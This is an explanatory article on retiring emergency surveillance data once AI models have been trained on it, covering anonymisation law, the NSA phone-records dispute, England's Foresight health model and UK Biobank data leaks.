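# Retiring emergency surveillance data after it has trained AI models

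## Emergency data and the models trained on it

In a pandemic, a war or the aftermath of a terrorist attack, legislatures grant powers that they would refuse in ordinary times. Health agencies, armies and intelligence services use those powers to obtain phone records, location histories, medical files or private messages. This collection usually comes with a promise that it will stop, and that the data will be deleted, when the crisis ends. Retiring the data means keeping that promise, which was never easy. It has become harder since the holders of the data began to train artificial intelligence (AI) models on it, because a trained model still works after the records are deleted.

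The promise mostly takes the form of a sunset clause, a legal provision that ends a power, or requires the deletion of data, at a set date or event. Hayden Dahmm, writing for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes it as a time limit that requires a government to pass new legislation if it wants to continue. The UK, Singapore, Canada and Israel all put sunset clauses into their Covid-19 emergency laws. Ending a power does not by itself delete the data officials have already collected under it, so the data needs its own clause. According to Dahmm, France's contact-tracing app had one in the form of automatic deletion.

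Purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one, applies while the data still exists. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out this rule in Article 5, which also lets holders keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. Under these rules, a health authority with a contact-tracing app can use a person's list of contacts to warn those contacts of an infection. It could not ordinarily give the list to tax inspectors, and it must dispose of the list when the warnings are no longer needed.

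Article 5 also makes exceptions for public-interest archiving, scientific or historical research, and statistics. It treats later use of data for these purposes as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards, and permits longer storage. An archive can keep emergency records under these exceptions, and arguably so can a research team that wants to train a model on them.

Several institutions already train models on data from wars and emergencies. In August 2026 Ukraine agreed to let British companies and researchers train AI on its battlefield data. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the data comes from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors and includes images of tanks, artillery, drones and infantry. A picture of a tank is not personal data, though a picture of a soldier may be. Other cases clearly involve personal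 data. In March 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* revealed that Unit 8200, a cyber-warfare squad in Israeli military intelligence, was building a large language model (a program that learns to predict and produce text) from millions of Arabic conversations obtained through surveillance in the occupied territories. The occupation dates from 1967, so "emergency" is a loose description, but the people on the recordings face the same difficulty as anyone whose data has been used to train a model. In medicine, researchers trained England's Foresight model on national health records under rules made for the pandemic.

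### How records become weights

A trained model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, the training program hides part of a record, has the formula guess the hidden part, and measures the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for every record in the dataset, often several times.

A model with a single weight is enough to show the effect. Suppose that a hospital wants to predict how many days patients will stay from the number of illnesses they already have. Its formula is

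days = *w* × illnesses

and the weight *w* starts at 0. After each patient the program applies the rule

new *w* = old *w* + 0.1 × (actual days − predicted days) × illnesses

Patient A had one illness and stayed two days. The formula predicts 0 days, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × 1, to 0.2. Patient B had two illnesses and stayed six days. The formula now predicts 0.4 days, which is 5.6 too few, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 5.6 × 2 = 1.12, to 1.32. If the hospital then shreds both files, the weight is still 1.32, and the formula still predicts about four days for a new patient with three illnesses. Shredding the files cannot change the weight because the calculation that used them has finished.

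*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a stored sum, where whoever holds the total can remove one person's number by subtracting it. The hospital cannot remove patient A from the trained weight this way. Patient A's file added 0.2 to the weight, and subtracting 0.2 from 1.32 leaves 1.12, but training on patient B alone would have produced 1.20. The results differ because A's file changed the prediction for B, and therefore how much B's file changed the weight.

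A real model can have billions of weights and train on millions of records. Every training step depends in this way on all the steps before it, so nobody can isolate one person's contribution. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy-protecting techniques for AI, describes a model's parameters as a complex mixture of the whole training dataset. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) divides this mixture into details specific to single records and general features that many records share. Developers want the general features, but the model also contains specific details because large neural networks can store some of their training examples, which researchers call memorisation. A stranger could learn nothing about patient A from the number 1.32, but might learn something about a patient from a large model trained on their record.

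*Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes erasure from unlearning. Erasure removes stored files or disables access to them. Unlearning tries to remove, or at least limit, the influence of particular data on a model's weights and outputs, and it has become a research field of its own. A ministry that announces the "deletion" of its emergency data has normally carried out erasure.

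### What there is to retire

By the time an emergency ends, the data has usually spread well beyond the database that first held it. Makovska and colleagues note that deletion has to reach copies, caches and derived products, in systems that engineers mostly designed to accumulate data. Where somebody has also trained a model, a full inventory would cover the following:

- the original records, on the systems of the agency that collected them
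- copies, such as backups, temporary caches, and extracts in the hands of contractors, partner agencies or universities
- derived data, which is anything that someone computed from the records, such as linked tables, risk scores, statistics, or synthetic records that a program generated to resemble the real ones
- the model's weights, together with its checkpoints, the copies that developers save at intervals during training so that they can resume after a fault or go back to an earlier version
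- models built from the first one, by fine-tuning (continuing its training on new data for a special task) or by distillation (training a second model to imitate the first one's answers)
- decisions that officials have already taken with the help of the data or the model, such as a refused benefit, a name on a watch list or a change in how a hospital assigns its beds

Erasing the original records leaves everything else on the list unchanged. Distilled models are particularly easy to overlook because their developers may never have held any of the records and may not know where the first model's training data came from. Decisions are the only items on the list that nobody can delete. An authority can reverse a refusal or take a name off a list, but it first has to know which decisions the data influenced, and the records it has promised to destroy may be the only way to find out.

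### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

Holders of emergency data can often anonymise it instead of deleting it. In March 2023 Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, told states that they must definitively delete or anonymise pandemic data once it had served its purpose, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on Torture* (2023). Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), likewise lets holders choose between destroying personal information and de-identifying it. Holders who anonymise or de-identify data keep a version of it, so the definition of "anonymous" matters a great deal.

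In pseudonymised data, codes replace names and identifying numbers. A hospital extract might list "patient 48213" with a year of birth, a postcode and a series of diagnoses. Somebody may hold the key that links codes to names, and even without it the remaining details can be enough to identify one person. In *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, distinguishes pseudonymisation, which weakens the link between data and a person, from anonymisation, which makes the data unlinkable to anyone. Pseudonymised data therefore remains personal data for whoever can trace it back. Anonymous data falls outside EU data protection law, so the duties to limit its use and eventually delete it no longer apply.

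A draft that the board released for public comment in July 2026, EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), sets out how to tell whether data is anonymous. A holder first asks whether the information relates to a person at all. If it does, the next question is whether anyone could identify that person by means that they are reasonably likely to use. The chance of identification does not have to be zero, but it has to be insignificant in practice. The holder can then check the data against three criteria:

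- no record isolation: no combination of details in the data is unique to one person
- no linkage: nobody can match a record with information about the same person elsewhere
- no inference: nobody can work out something specific and meaningful about a person from the data

Data that meets all three is safely anonymous. Data that fails one needs further analysis.

Removing names is rarely enough to make data anonymous. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company receives precise location data from a mobile app, removes the direct identifiers and arranges the data into 24-hour tracks. One track shows a user in the same residential building every night and in the same commercial building from nine to five, so anyone who looks at it can infer where that user lives and works. Statistics can also reveal information about individuals. If a company publishes that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total,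 and an internal report puts the cost of a team of five of them at €480,000, a reader of both can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The EDPB's guidelines apply the same reasoning to AI models, since a user may be able to prompt a model into revealing something new about a particular individual.

Under the draft, the same file can be anonymous in one organisation's hands and personal in another's. When a hospital sends coded extracts to an independent research institute, the institute may have no realistic way to identify the patients, although the hospital does. Anonymity can also lapse, because identification tends to become more likely as techniques improve and more outside information becomes available. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification quicker and cheaper. Pandemic data that an agency kept as "anonymised" in 2022 may therefore no longer be anonymous, in which case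 it is personal data again and the legal duties return.

### Three aims of unwinding

People who agree that emergency data "must go" can want different results. The privacy aim is to prevent anyone from recovering facts about individuals from whatever remains. The capability aim is to prevent anyone from keeping the powers that the data made possible, such as a model's ability to predict who will fall ill or sort intercepted messages. The accountability aim is to let the public, including courts, inquiries and historians, learn what the authorities collected and what they did with it.

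A model can keep the capability it gained from personal data without exposing anyone. In another EDPB example, a bank has anonymised records of old loans, which show that applicants with certain characteristics tend not to repay. The bank applies this pattern to a new applicant who was never in the dataset. This does not make the old records any less anonymous, because the conclusion rests on a general pattern, not on any particular borrower's file. Similarly, even if a version of the Unit 8200 model could not reproduce a single intercepted conversation, its ability in spoken Palestinian Arabic would still come from the interceptions.

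Whether it is objectionable to keep a model after deleting the emergency data it was trained on depends on what one thinks the harm of emergency collection is. If the harm is exposure, a model that exposes nobody does no further harm, and destroying such a model in medicine would only hurt the patients it might have helped. Those who think retirement should also remove the capabilities gained from the data reply that the public granted an extraordinary power for a limited time. An agency that can keep whatever it builds in that time gains from the emergency and has a reason to collect as widely as possible in the next one.

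Accountability, however, requires preserving evidence. Citizens of the former East Germany could read what informers had reported about them because the Stasi, the secret police, had not destroyed all its files. For AI, the evidence includes the model, since investigators checking whether it treated some group unfairly will want to run it and know which records it was trained on.

Destroying all the data can serve privacy and capability at the expense of accountability, as a dispute over American phone records shows. Under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected telephone metadata in bulk (who called whom, when and for how long). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which authorised the programme, required the agency to destroy the records within five years. By early 2014 the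 government faced lawsuits over the programme, and it asked permission to keep older records as evidence, with NSA staff allowed access only to make sure the records survived. On 7 March FISC (2014) refused. The judge, Reggie Walton, reasoned that Section 215 allowed collection only for foreign intelligence, as Lawfare's *FISC Rejects Government's Request to Retain Metadata Beyond Five Years* explains, and that records of that age were probably worthless for it.

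If the NSA had gone on to wipe everything, nobody could have looked up a citizen's old calls, the agency would have lost the database it used to trace contacts, and the people suing over the programme would have lost evidence of what it had collected. The plaintiffs went to a federal court in California, which temporarily barred the destruction on 10 March. Two days later, a second order from FISC (2014) let the government keep the records for the time being.

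Bulk collection ended on 28 November 2015, according to the government's *Minimization Procedures Applicable to the Retention of Bulk Metadata*. The Intercept (2015) reported that officials had announced in July that the NSA would destroy the records as soon as it no longer had to preserve them for the litigation. The NSA still held them in May 2016. The Washington Times (2016) noted that some of the groups demanding a purge were also helping to bring the lawsuits that prevented one. By then the government had stopped using the records for analysis. It could not analyze them while the restriction lasted, and the evidence remained available to the courts, but callers' privacy depended on the good conduct of the agency the plaintiffs were suing.

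## England's pandemic health records and the Foresight model

The dispute over the NSA's phone records concerned only the records. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) holds both the records it collected in an emergency and the Foresight model that researchers trained on them. The case is unusually well documented, but much of the documentation comes from people who took a side.

### GP records for Covid-19 only

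General practitioners (GPs), the family doctors of the NHS, keep the fullest record of a patient's health. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each practice is legally responsible for its own patients' records and decides how to share them. The health secretary can override that control by issuing a direction under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which orders the national health body to set up a system for collecting or analysing information. The body can then require practices to supply the information.

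The Covid-19 Public Health Directions 2020 were of this kind. Under them the national body (NHS Digital, whose functions passed to NHS England in 2023) built a dataset called GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research. It holds diagnoses, prescriptions and similar events recorded as standard codes, but not doctors' free-text notes. medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, says in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) that the dataset contains the whole coded history of every GP patient in England who had not opted out of sharing GP data, and that the NHS was still adding to it in July 2025.

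Officials promised to use the data only for the pandemic. In 2020, GP practices were told to publish this promise on their websites, according to medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* (2026). In *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, NHS England's director of privacy, Gray (2026), told its board that the organisation could share the data only for Covid-19 research until the health secretary issued new directions in February 2026.

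One of the approved users was a consortium of universities studying Covid-19 and diseases of the heart and circulation. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, legally part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), coordinates it. *Linked electronic health records for research on a nationwide cohort* (Wood, Denholm and colleagues, 2021) describes the consortium's data, which linked the records of more than 54 million people. The researchers worked inside NHS England's secure data environment, a controlled computer system where approved researchers analyse records and only checked results may leave.

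NHS England approved the consortium as a whole. Individual studies then went to an Approvals and Oversight Board run by the data science centre, which took about a month on average to decide. This arrangement saved time in 2020, when officials needed answers about a new disease. It was still in place in December 2023, when the board considered a proposal from King's College London and University College London to train a generative AI model. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register, lists a start date of 3 December and dates both approval and data access to 22 December.

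### How Foresight works

*Foresight*, a set of slides by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, presents the model with the slogan that Foresight is to health records as GPT is to text. GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next fragment of a text, and Foresight learns to predict the next event in a medical history.

The researchers turn each patient's record into a sequence of tokens, the units the model reads. Some tokens give fixed facts about the patient, others mark the calendar year and the patient's age, and the rest are medical events in date order. For a woman who developed diabetes and began taking metformin in 2019, then caught Covid-19 in 2020, the sequence would contain her fixed details, then 2019, her age and the codes for diabetes and metformin, then 2020, her new age and the code for a positive test. During training, the model always predicts the next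 token. The vocabulary has about 40,000 tokens, many of them taken from the standard coding systems for diseases, operations and clinical terms.

A trained model can continue a history past its last entry. If the researchers have it continue the same woman's history 100 times, and 12 of those possible futures include a heart attack within a year, they can put her risk at 12 per cent. The same method works for any event in the vocabulary and over any period. Ellershaw and colleagues planned to test it on the risk of about 1,500 diseases, both in the 30 days after a Covid-19 infection and over the whole of 2023. They also planned to compare it with a much simpler statistical model and to check its accuracy separately by age, sex and ethnicity.

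The model is tiny by the standards of modern AI. It has 243 million weights and was trained in four days on eight Nvidia A10s, a modest type of graphics processor. According to the slides, the team borrowed only the architecture of Llama, Meta's language model, and set the weights to random numbers before training. Everything the model can do therefore comes from NHS records, and it has no earlier version free of patient data to go back to. ZME Science, a popular science site, described the model as based on Llama 2, but this is true only of its architecture. The team had tried out an older Foresight at two London hospital trusts, according to NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre that took part, but the national model did not start from it.

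Published counts of the training data differ. Ellershaw and colleagues give 57 million people, about 8 billion events and 8 datasets. The May 2025 announcement also gives 57 million people, but medConfidential cites 55 million from the paper the researchers released in August 2026. Some of the gap may be patients the team set aside to test the model. McCool's *UK researchers to train generative model on 57 million health records* gives more than 10 billion events. The project's entry in the HDR UK register lists 29 datasets, including maternity, mental health and heart surgery records. According to medConfidential's reading of NHS England's register, the consortium as a whole had 49.

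The number of datasets matters to anyone who later tries to trace a particular source into the model. medConfidential argues in its 2026 article *The Adolescent Health Study* that the consortium had no internal barriers, so each project could access every dataset the consortium held. If so, only NHS England's logs could show which records the researchers used. The use of the Covid-only GP data is not in doubt, because the register lists it.

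### The announcement and the pause

The universities announced the model on 7 May 2025, with supporting quotations from two cabinet ministers, and argued that a national dataset makes predictions fairer. Chris Tomlinson, one of the lead researchers, said in NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* that a model must be trained on data from all patients and conditions if it is to benefit them all. Medical research often leaves out minority groups and people with rare diseases, but a dataset of the whole population includes them. The universities also stressed that the data and model would stay under strict NHS control. Amazon Web Services and Databricks, which supplied the computing, had no access to either.

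medConfidential complains that the publicity hardly mentioned Covid-19 until the project was in trouble. The restriction was public at the time, however. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025), published in the same month, reported that the pilot could be used only for Covid-19 research and drew on data from November 2018 to the end of 2023. In that article Richard Dobson, another lead researcher, also spoke of adding clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans.

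The doctors whose records were in the dataset learned about the model late. On 29 May the Joint GP IT Committee, which represents the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners, emailed NHS England to recommend that it refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and pause the project in the meantime. According to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), the committee complained that nobody had told it that GP data collected for Covid-19 research had been used to train an AI model.

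NHS England paused the project within days. According to medConfidential's account of the minutes, NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data heard about two decisions on 5 June. One suspended Foresight pending an investigation. The other stopped the data science centre from approving its own projects and sent all new ones to the advisory group. A week later the group examined the projects the centre had approved but not yet started, and declined to support most of them. It later accepted eight after the applicants rewrote them, but advised NHS England to check that any changes stayed within the 2020 Directions.

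The minutes are the strongest evidence that something had gone wrong with approvals, because they record the view of NHS England's own advisers rather than that of a campaign group. The advisers never examined Foresight, so the minutes do not show that it would have failed.

### Was it Covid-19 research?

Whether the researchers kept the promise of 2020 depends mostly on whether Foresight counts as research on Covid-19. They have a reasonable case that it does. The project's full title refers to patient trajectories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", and they tested the model on what happened to people after infection and on the pandemic's indirect effects, such as late diagnoses. According to the HDR UK register entry, earlier Covid models each answered one narrow question, such as the risk of death after admission to hospital, and were of little help when the question changed. A general model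 might be ready for the next pandemic.

The same entry also describes plans for "a single model for all diseases in all individuals", with uses that include virtual screening and simulated drug trials. The slides of Ellershaw and colleagues list three aims: to show that the NHS could train AI models on national data at scale, to predict Covid-19 outcomes, and to stimulate a debate about how the NHS should use its data for all patients. These are respectable aims, but the first and last have little to do with the pandemic. A general model is hard to fit into a promise of this type, because it learns about every condition in the records, whatever its makers first used it for. If a Covid purpose was enough to justify Foresight, the limit would exclude very little.

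medConfidential adds a point about timing. The group accepts that officials in 2020 had to give researchers the benefit of the doubt, and that the project as a whole could have been done safely. Its objection is that work on Foresight began when the emergency exceptions to the normal confidentiality rules had already wound down. One consequence concerns the National Data Opt-out, by which patients can refuse the use of their records for research and planning. The NHS did not apply it to pandemic projects, which medConfidential considers legitimate. If Foresight was not a pandemic project, NHS England should at least have considered whether the opt-out applied. ZME Science reported that the training data excluded people who had declined to share their GP records, but that their hospital visits, vaccinations and entries in national registries could still go in.

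NHS England's defence rests on the secure environment and the removal of direct identifiers. Its *Foresight AI case study* describes the data as de-identified and the privacy standards as strict. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called the NHS's data anonymised, which is a stronger claim and almost certainly wrong in this case. medConfidential gives the example of a woman with three or more children. The NHS has removed her name, her address and the children's dates of birth, but the dates of her maternity care remain. Together, those dates are very likely unique to her, and someone who knew them could find every other diagnosis recorded under the same code. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, conceded to reporters that with rich health data it is very hard to be completely certain that nobody could be identified.

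### The complaint to the regulator

medConfidential sent its complaint to the ICO on 6 July 2025, when the regulator was already looking into one from the BMA. It argued that Foresight had skipped the review by the advisory group and a further review, by representatives of the medical profession, that NHS England had promised for projects using GP data. NHS England's public register of data uses did not describe the model. The group also said that more than 100 other projects had gone through the data science centre's own process. In its view NHS England was treating the matter too narrowly and investigating decisions that it already regarded as its own to make.

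Much of the complaint concerned who was the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used and is legally responsible for it. NHS England's register listed HDR UK as the applicant but not as a controller. medConfidential argued that HDR UK had still acted as one by deciding which projects could go ahead.

The ICO appears not to have published a decision. Its public disclosure log includes a request for its correspondence with NHS England about the model, ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), which it answered on 26 September, withholding some of the information. The only public account of the outcome comes from medConfidential, which was on the losing side. The group says that HDR UK told the ICO it had made no decisions about access, and that the ICO accepted this and found that NHS England was the controller, which ended the complaint against HDR UK. It says the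 ICO also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted that it was Covid-19 research because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's word for it.

These findings are compatible, because a project can break a health body's procedures without breaking data protection law. But if medConfidential's account is right, nobody outside the NHS and HDR UK checked the claim that Foresight was Covid-19 research.

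### The August 2026 preprint and the weights

In August 2026 the researchers, some of them former HDR UK staff, released a preprint, a paper not yet peer-reviewed. medConfidential quotes it at length and uses it to reopen the question of who controlled the data. The contributor statement credits Cathie Sudlow, formerly HDR UK's chief scientist, with coordinating approvals for the data, and the paper gives the data science centre's email address for access requests. The address is weak evidence of control, since an office can handle applications without deciding them. The board's written procedure is better evidence for medConfidential's case because it gave the board the power to approve or reject each project.

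The preprint also gives the clearest description of what existed when the work stopped. The researchers "had trained several iterations" of the model, including at least one on the full training dataset. They had generated several sets of predictions and begun to measure their accuracy. They had not yet asked NHS England to check any of the results for release, so none had left the environment. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) asks what, in that case, the confident claims about the model in May 2025 were based on. The question is fair, because the announcement described the model's potential and outsiders had no results by which to judge it.

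Foresight is therefore several sets of weights. All the evidence indicates that they still exist inside NHS England's secure data environment, under its control. In its 2025 complaint, medConfidential said it understood that the model was in a locked folder there and that NHS England had refused requests to remove it. The researchers wrote in 2026 that they had lost access to their work, which suggests that NHS England has withheld it without destroying it. NHS England describes the project as "currently paused" in its case study. No public document reports that the weights have been deleted or lists the versions and checkpoints that remain.

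medConfidential also alleges that HDR UK applied to move its work to a smaller secure environment in Wales. If NHS England agreed and the model went too, a second institution would have custody of it. Moving it would be technically easy, because at four bytes per weight, a common format, one copy takes up just under a gigabyte. What keeps the weights in place is the rule that nothing leaves the environment unchecked. Checking a model is harder than checking a table of results, and medConfidential notes that the project had no plan for showing that its model did not contain personal data.

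The project cannot restart unless someone requests it. medConfidential says that the researchers have never submitted Foresight to the advisory group, although other teams rewrote their applications and won its support. The project has therefore been paused since June 2025 without a decision to approve or retire the model.

### The 2026 Directions

While the model remained inaccessible, the government widened the permitted uses of the GP records. In February 2026 the health secretary, Wes Streeting, issued the GPES Data for Consented Research Directions, which took effect on 10 February. Gray explains that they require NHS England to share the GP data it already holds for Covid-19 purposes with approved studies in other areas of health research. A study can receive a person's data only if that person, or somebody acting on their behalf, has explicitly consented to its use in that study. The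 only exception is for people who lack the mental capacity to decide, where the law on capacity permits the research.

Our Future Health, Genomics England and UK Biobank, which follows half a million volunteers, are seeking approval. The studies must sign data sharing agreements, and may pass the records on to other researchers only through a secure data environment. NHS England audited how each study had obtained consent. A panel that included the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners, whose joint committee had objected to Foresight, was satisfied with the audits. In support of the change, NHS England argues that some diagnoses and risk factors appear only in GP records, so studies without those records get a partial and sometimes biased view of their volunteers' health. Using the existing dataset also saves practices from answering a separate request from every study.

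medConfidential considers the change a breach of the 2020 promise. NHS England told practices that they did not need to take any action, so those that had published the pandemic-only wording were still showing it to patients after it had stopped being true. The group expects people to be less willing to share data in the next pandemic. It also objects to UK Biobank as a recipient, citing The Guardian's discovery in March 2026 that users of the study had repeatedly posted volunteers' hospital records on the open internet.

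The consent rule partly answers this objection, because volunteers in these studies agreed to share their health data for research, whatever the government had promised everybody else. The 57 million people whose records trained Foresight gave no such agreement, so the 2026 Directions would not permit a new model trained on the whole population's GP records. The Directions do not settle what should happen to the existing model. medConfidential says officials are discussing a second set of directions, for groups of patients who have not consented.

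## Finding every copy and every model

Foresight's weights seem to have stayed in one place. Data and models that have been shared between several organisations are harder to account for. A deletion order covers only the items someone has listed, so an agency that intends to keep its promise has to start with an inventory.

The inventory depends on lineage, the record of which sources went into each dataset or model and which later datasets or models were built from it. Much of that record is in logs, which most systems delete after a set period, so the agency should first stop its logs from expiring. When UK Biobank (2026) investigated a leak from its research platform, which had been open to researchers since 2021, the audit logs it obtained went back only to mid-2024 and may have been incomplete.

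### Following the records forward

Suppose a regional health agency collected test results and contact lists during an epidemic, and a university used them to train WardCast, a fictional model that forecasts which patients will need a hospital bed. The agency now has to find everything that came from those records.

The original database is the easiest copy to find, because system documentation and supplier contracts name it. People tend to forget its duplicates, such as a replica that takes over if the main server fails, or a test system that a developer once filled with real records. A supplier may also hold a full copy. DNAnexus, which runs UK Biobank's platform, keeps its own copy of all the study's data and creates every research project from it, according to its *Data release versions*. DNAnexus numbers each release, so an investigator who knows a project's release number can work out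 which records the project could have contained.

Staff miss backups because software makes them automatically. The backup schedule and retention settings show which copies exist and when each one expires. Restoring a backup can also bring back deleted data, as when the agency deletes a record in May and restores an April backup in June.

Data-sharing agreements list the bodies that were allowed to receive extracts, and transfer logs show what the agency sent. The agency needs both, because in an emergency an extract may go out before an agreement is signed. Neither shows what a recipient did with the data afterwards. A university may have passed its extract to a cloud company or a partner, and the agency can only ask the university whether it did. UK Biobank requires every institution to declare its affiliates and outside data processors once a year, which helps, but the declaration will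 omit any that the person completing it doesn't know about.

Researchers usually join an extract to other tables, drop some columns and save the result under a new name before analysing it. The access log may record that they opened the extract but not what they saved. A search by file name will not find these tables, but a search of file contents for the patient codes the agency issued might. UK Biobank's *Confirming data destruction in AMS*, a guide to the form on which researchers certify deletion, lists other places to check: cached files, email attachments, version histories, recycle bins, snapshots of virtual machines, synchronised folders and removable drives.

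A training set is harder to recognise. To train WardCast, the university's program turned each medical event into a number, much as the Foresight team turned events into tokens, so a search for codes or diagnoses finds nothing. The preparation script names the files it reads and the file it writes, so it can be used to find the training set. Teams also forget the records they set aside to test the model.

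Training logs normally record the date, settings and input files of each run and where the program saved checkpoints. Trial, abandoned and restarted runs can all leave weights behind, but people often look up only the run that produced the published model. A model register, an organisation's list of its models, may have one entry for WardCast and none for its trial runs.

Weights files are also easy to copy and rename. The agency can recognise a renamed copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash. The method fails if somebody has rounded the weights to save memory, because changing one digit changes the hash.

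A fine-tuned model often comes with a settings file that names the model it started from, and its weights still resemble the original's. A distilled model has neither of these signs, because its developers needed only WardCast's answers. The agency can instead look for evidence in the log of queries to WardCast and in the file where the developers saved the replies. If hospitals used WardCast through a website that kept no query log, the agency may never find a model distilled from it.

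Inventories often miss synthetic records because people assume from the word "synthetic" that there is nothing to declare. Whether they need declaring depends on how they were generated. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* lets researchers make synthetic data only from published summary statistics or from simulations that need no individual records. It forbids passing off real values as synthetic, for instance by reshuffling participants' identification numbers, and requires anyone who publishes synthetic data to explain how they made it. Without such an explanation, the agency should assume that the data came from real records.

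The last items to find are the results that researchers took away. A secure environment that checks outputs should have a register of every file it released. Without checks, researchers can take out a table with one row per patient, or a file of model weights, as "results". Results may also come back and spread again. For example, researchers return datasets they have derived to UK Biobank, which offers them to other researchers through a catalogue.

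### Working back from the models

Tracing the data forward to the models stops wherever a record is missing, so the agency should also start from the models and trace back to the data. It can ask each department and partner which models they run and what data trained them. Invoices for graphics processors may point to unregistered training runs, and published papers may describe unregistered models.

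When the two searches disagree, as the published counts of Foresight's datasets do, somebody has to find out why. Recording a model when a team first proposes it takes less work. According to minutes quoted by medConfidential, NHS England's advisers asked for this when they reviewed other projects from the same data science centre. They wanted each application to be open about any creation of data models.

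### The US Army's files on civilians

In 1965 the US Army began collecting intelligence on domestic political activity, and it greatly expanded the work after the riots of 1967. After Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the programme in 1970, officials issued denials and members of Congress began to ask questions. That October, the Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970) reported that the Army claimed to have dismantled its computer files at Fort Holabird in Maryland, but still had 375 copies of a two-volume encyclopedia of dissent.

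Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee on constitutional rights held hearings in February and March 1971. NZPA-Reuter's *Surveillance of civilians*, a wire report from the second day, said that at least four Army agents were due to describe their spying. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) that the Army had created files on some 100,000 Americans and about as many organisations. A 1972 staff report for the Senate Judiciary Committee confirms that the Defense Department ordered the Army's reports on civilians destroyed. Its preface approves of the order because most of the reports described peaceful citizens and had no practical value to commanders.

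An order shows only what the department intended. The figure of 375 surviving copies deserves some caution because it comes from a press article that also put the number of people on file in the millions, far above the Senate's later count. The claim is still plausible, since the Army's assurance concerned a computer system and the encyclopedia was on paper. In an inventory, the encyclopedia would count as derived data, and its distribution list would be the record to look for.

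The inventory would also have had to cover the Army's sources. According to a statement at one of the Church Committee's 1975 hearings, much of the Army's raw material came from FBI reports. A Defense Department order could not apply to the FBI's files, so much of the same information probably survived there whatever the Army did. There was also little correspondence to show who else might have received copies. Robert Froehlke, an assistant secretary of defense, told senators in March 1971 that the White House and the Justice Department had given the military little or no written direction.

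### Copies of UK Biobank's data

UK Biobank collected its data with volunteers' consent, not under emergency powers. It had a signed contract with every institution and a register of approved projects, and it still lost track of copies of the data.

UK Biobank knows fairly well who was allowed to download its data, but much less about who still has it. From 2012 approved researchers could download coded records to their own computers. Their contracts required them to delete the data at the end of a project, usually after three years. By mid-2024, when the study moved most research onto its own platform, more than 4,000 projects had received downloads. In June 2026 UK Biobank's oversight committee counted about 1,500 institutions that had been allowed to download data. About 700 had not confirmed deletion, although their contracts had ended, and about 200 had exemptions to continue downloading.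 The committee gave no number for institutions that might have taken data off the platform against the rules.

Many copies became public when researchers shared their code. Journals increasingly require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some uploaded data along with it to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Rocher and Morley, in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, count at least 80 legal takedown notices. One exposed file contained millions of dated diagnoses for more than 400,000 UK Biobank participants. Lead Pakistan's *Confidential health records from UK BioBank project exposed online*, a repost of The Guardian's investigation, dates the 80 notices to the second half of 2025. GitHub complied with them, but much of the data was still available elsewhere.

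medConfidential's *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) adds that UK Biobank sends a legal notice only when it has failed to identify or reach the researcher. If so, each notice also marks a gap in its list of users. Researchers now have to register their code-sharing accounts, and UK Biobank searches GitHub and four similar sites every day. The search covers the full history of each file, because a researcher who deletes a table from the current version leaves it in the earlier ones.

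In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that somebody was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace. UK Biobank's monitoring had missed the listings. Staff checked more than 160 listings and found three that appeared to offer participants' records. They traced these by comparing the sellers' samples with the data each project had received. An emergency agency could do the same if it gave every recipient a different set of codes.

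In two of the leaks, people who were not registered on any project used a colleague's account, so an access log would have identified the wrong person. In the third, the codes in the seller's screenshot belonged to a project at a Beijing hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller matched one issued to a project in Shanghai. The committee could not explain this. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases the sellers altered participants' records before exporting them. The platform let researchers download their results without any check on whether the files contained people's records.

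Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings quickly. The minister Ian Murray told the Commons that UK Biobank could not be entirely sure what the listings had contained because they had been taken down (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026). A contractor later obtained five datasets linked to listings on the site, and only one held participants' records. An agency in this position should try to get a sample before asking for the listings to be removed.

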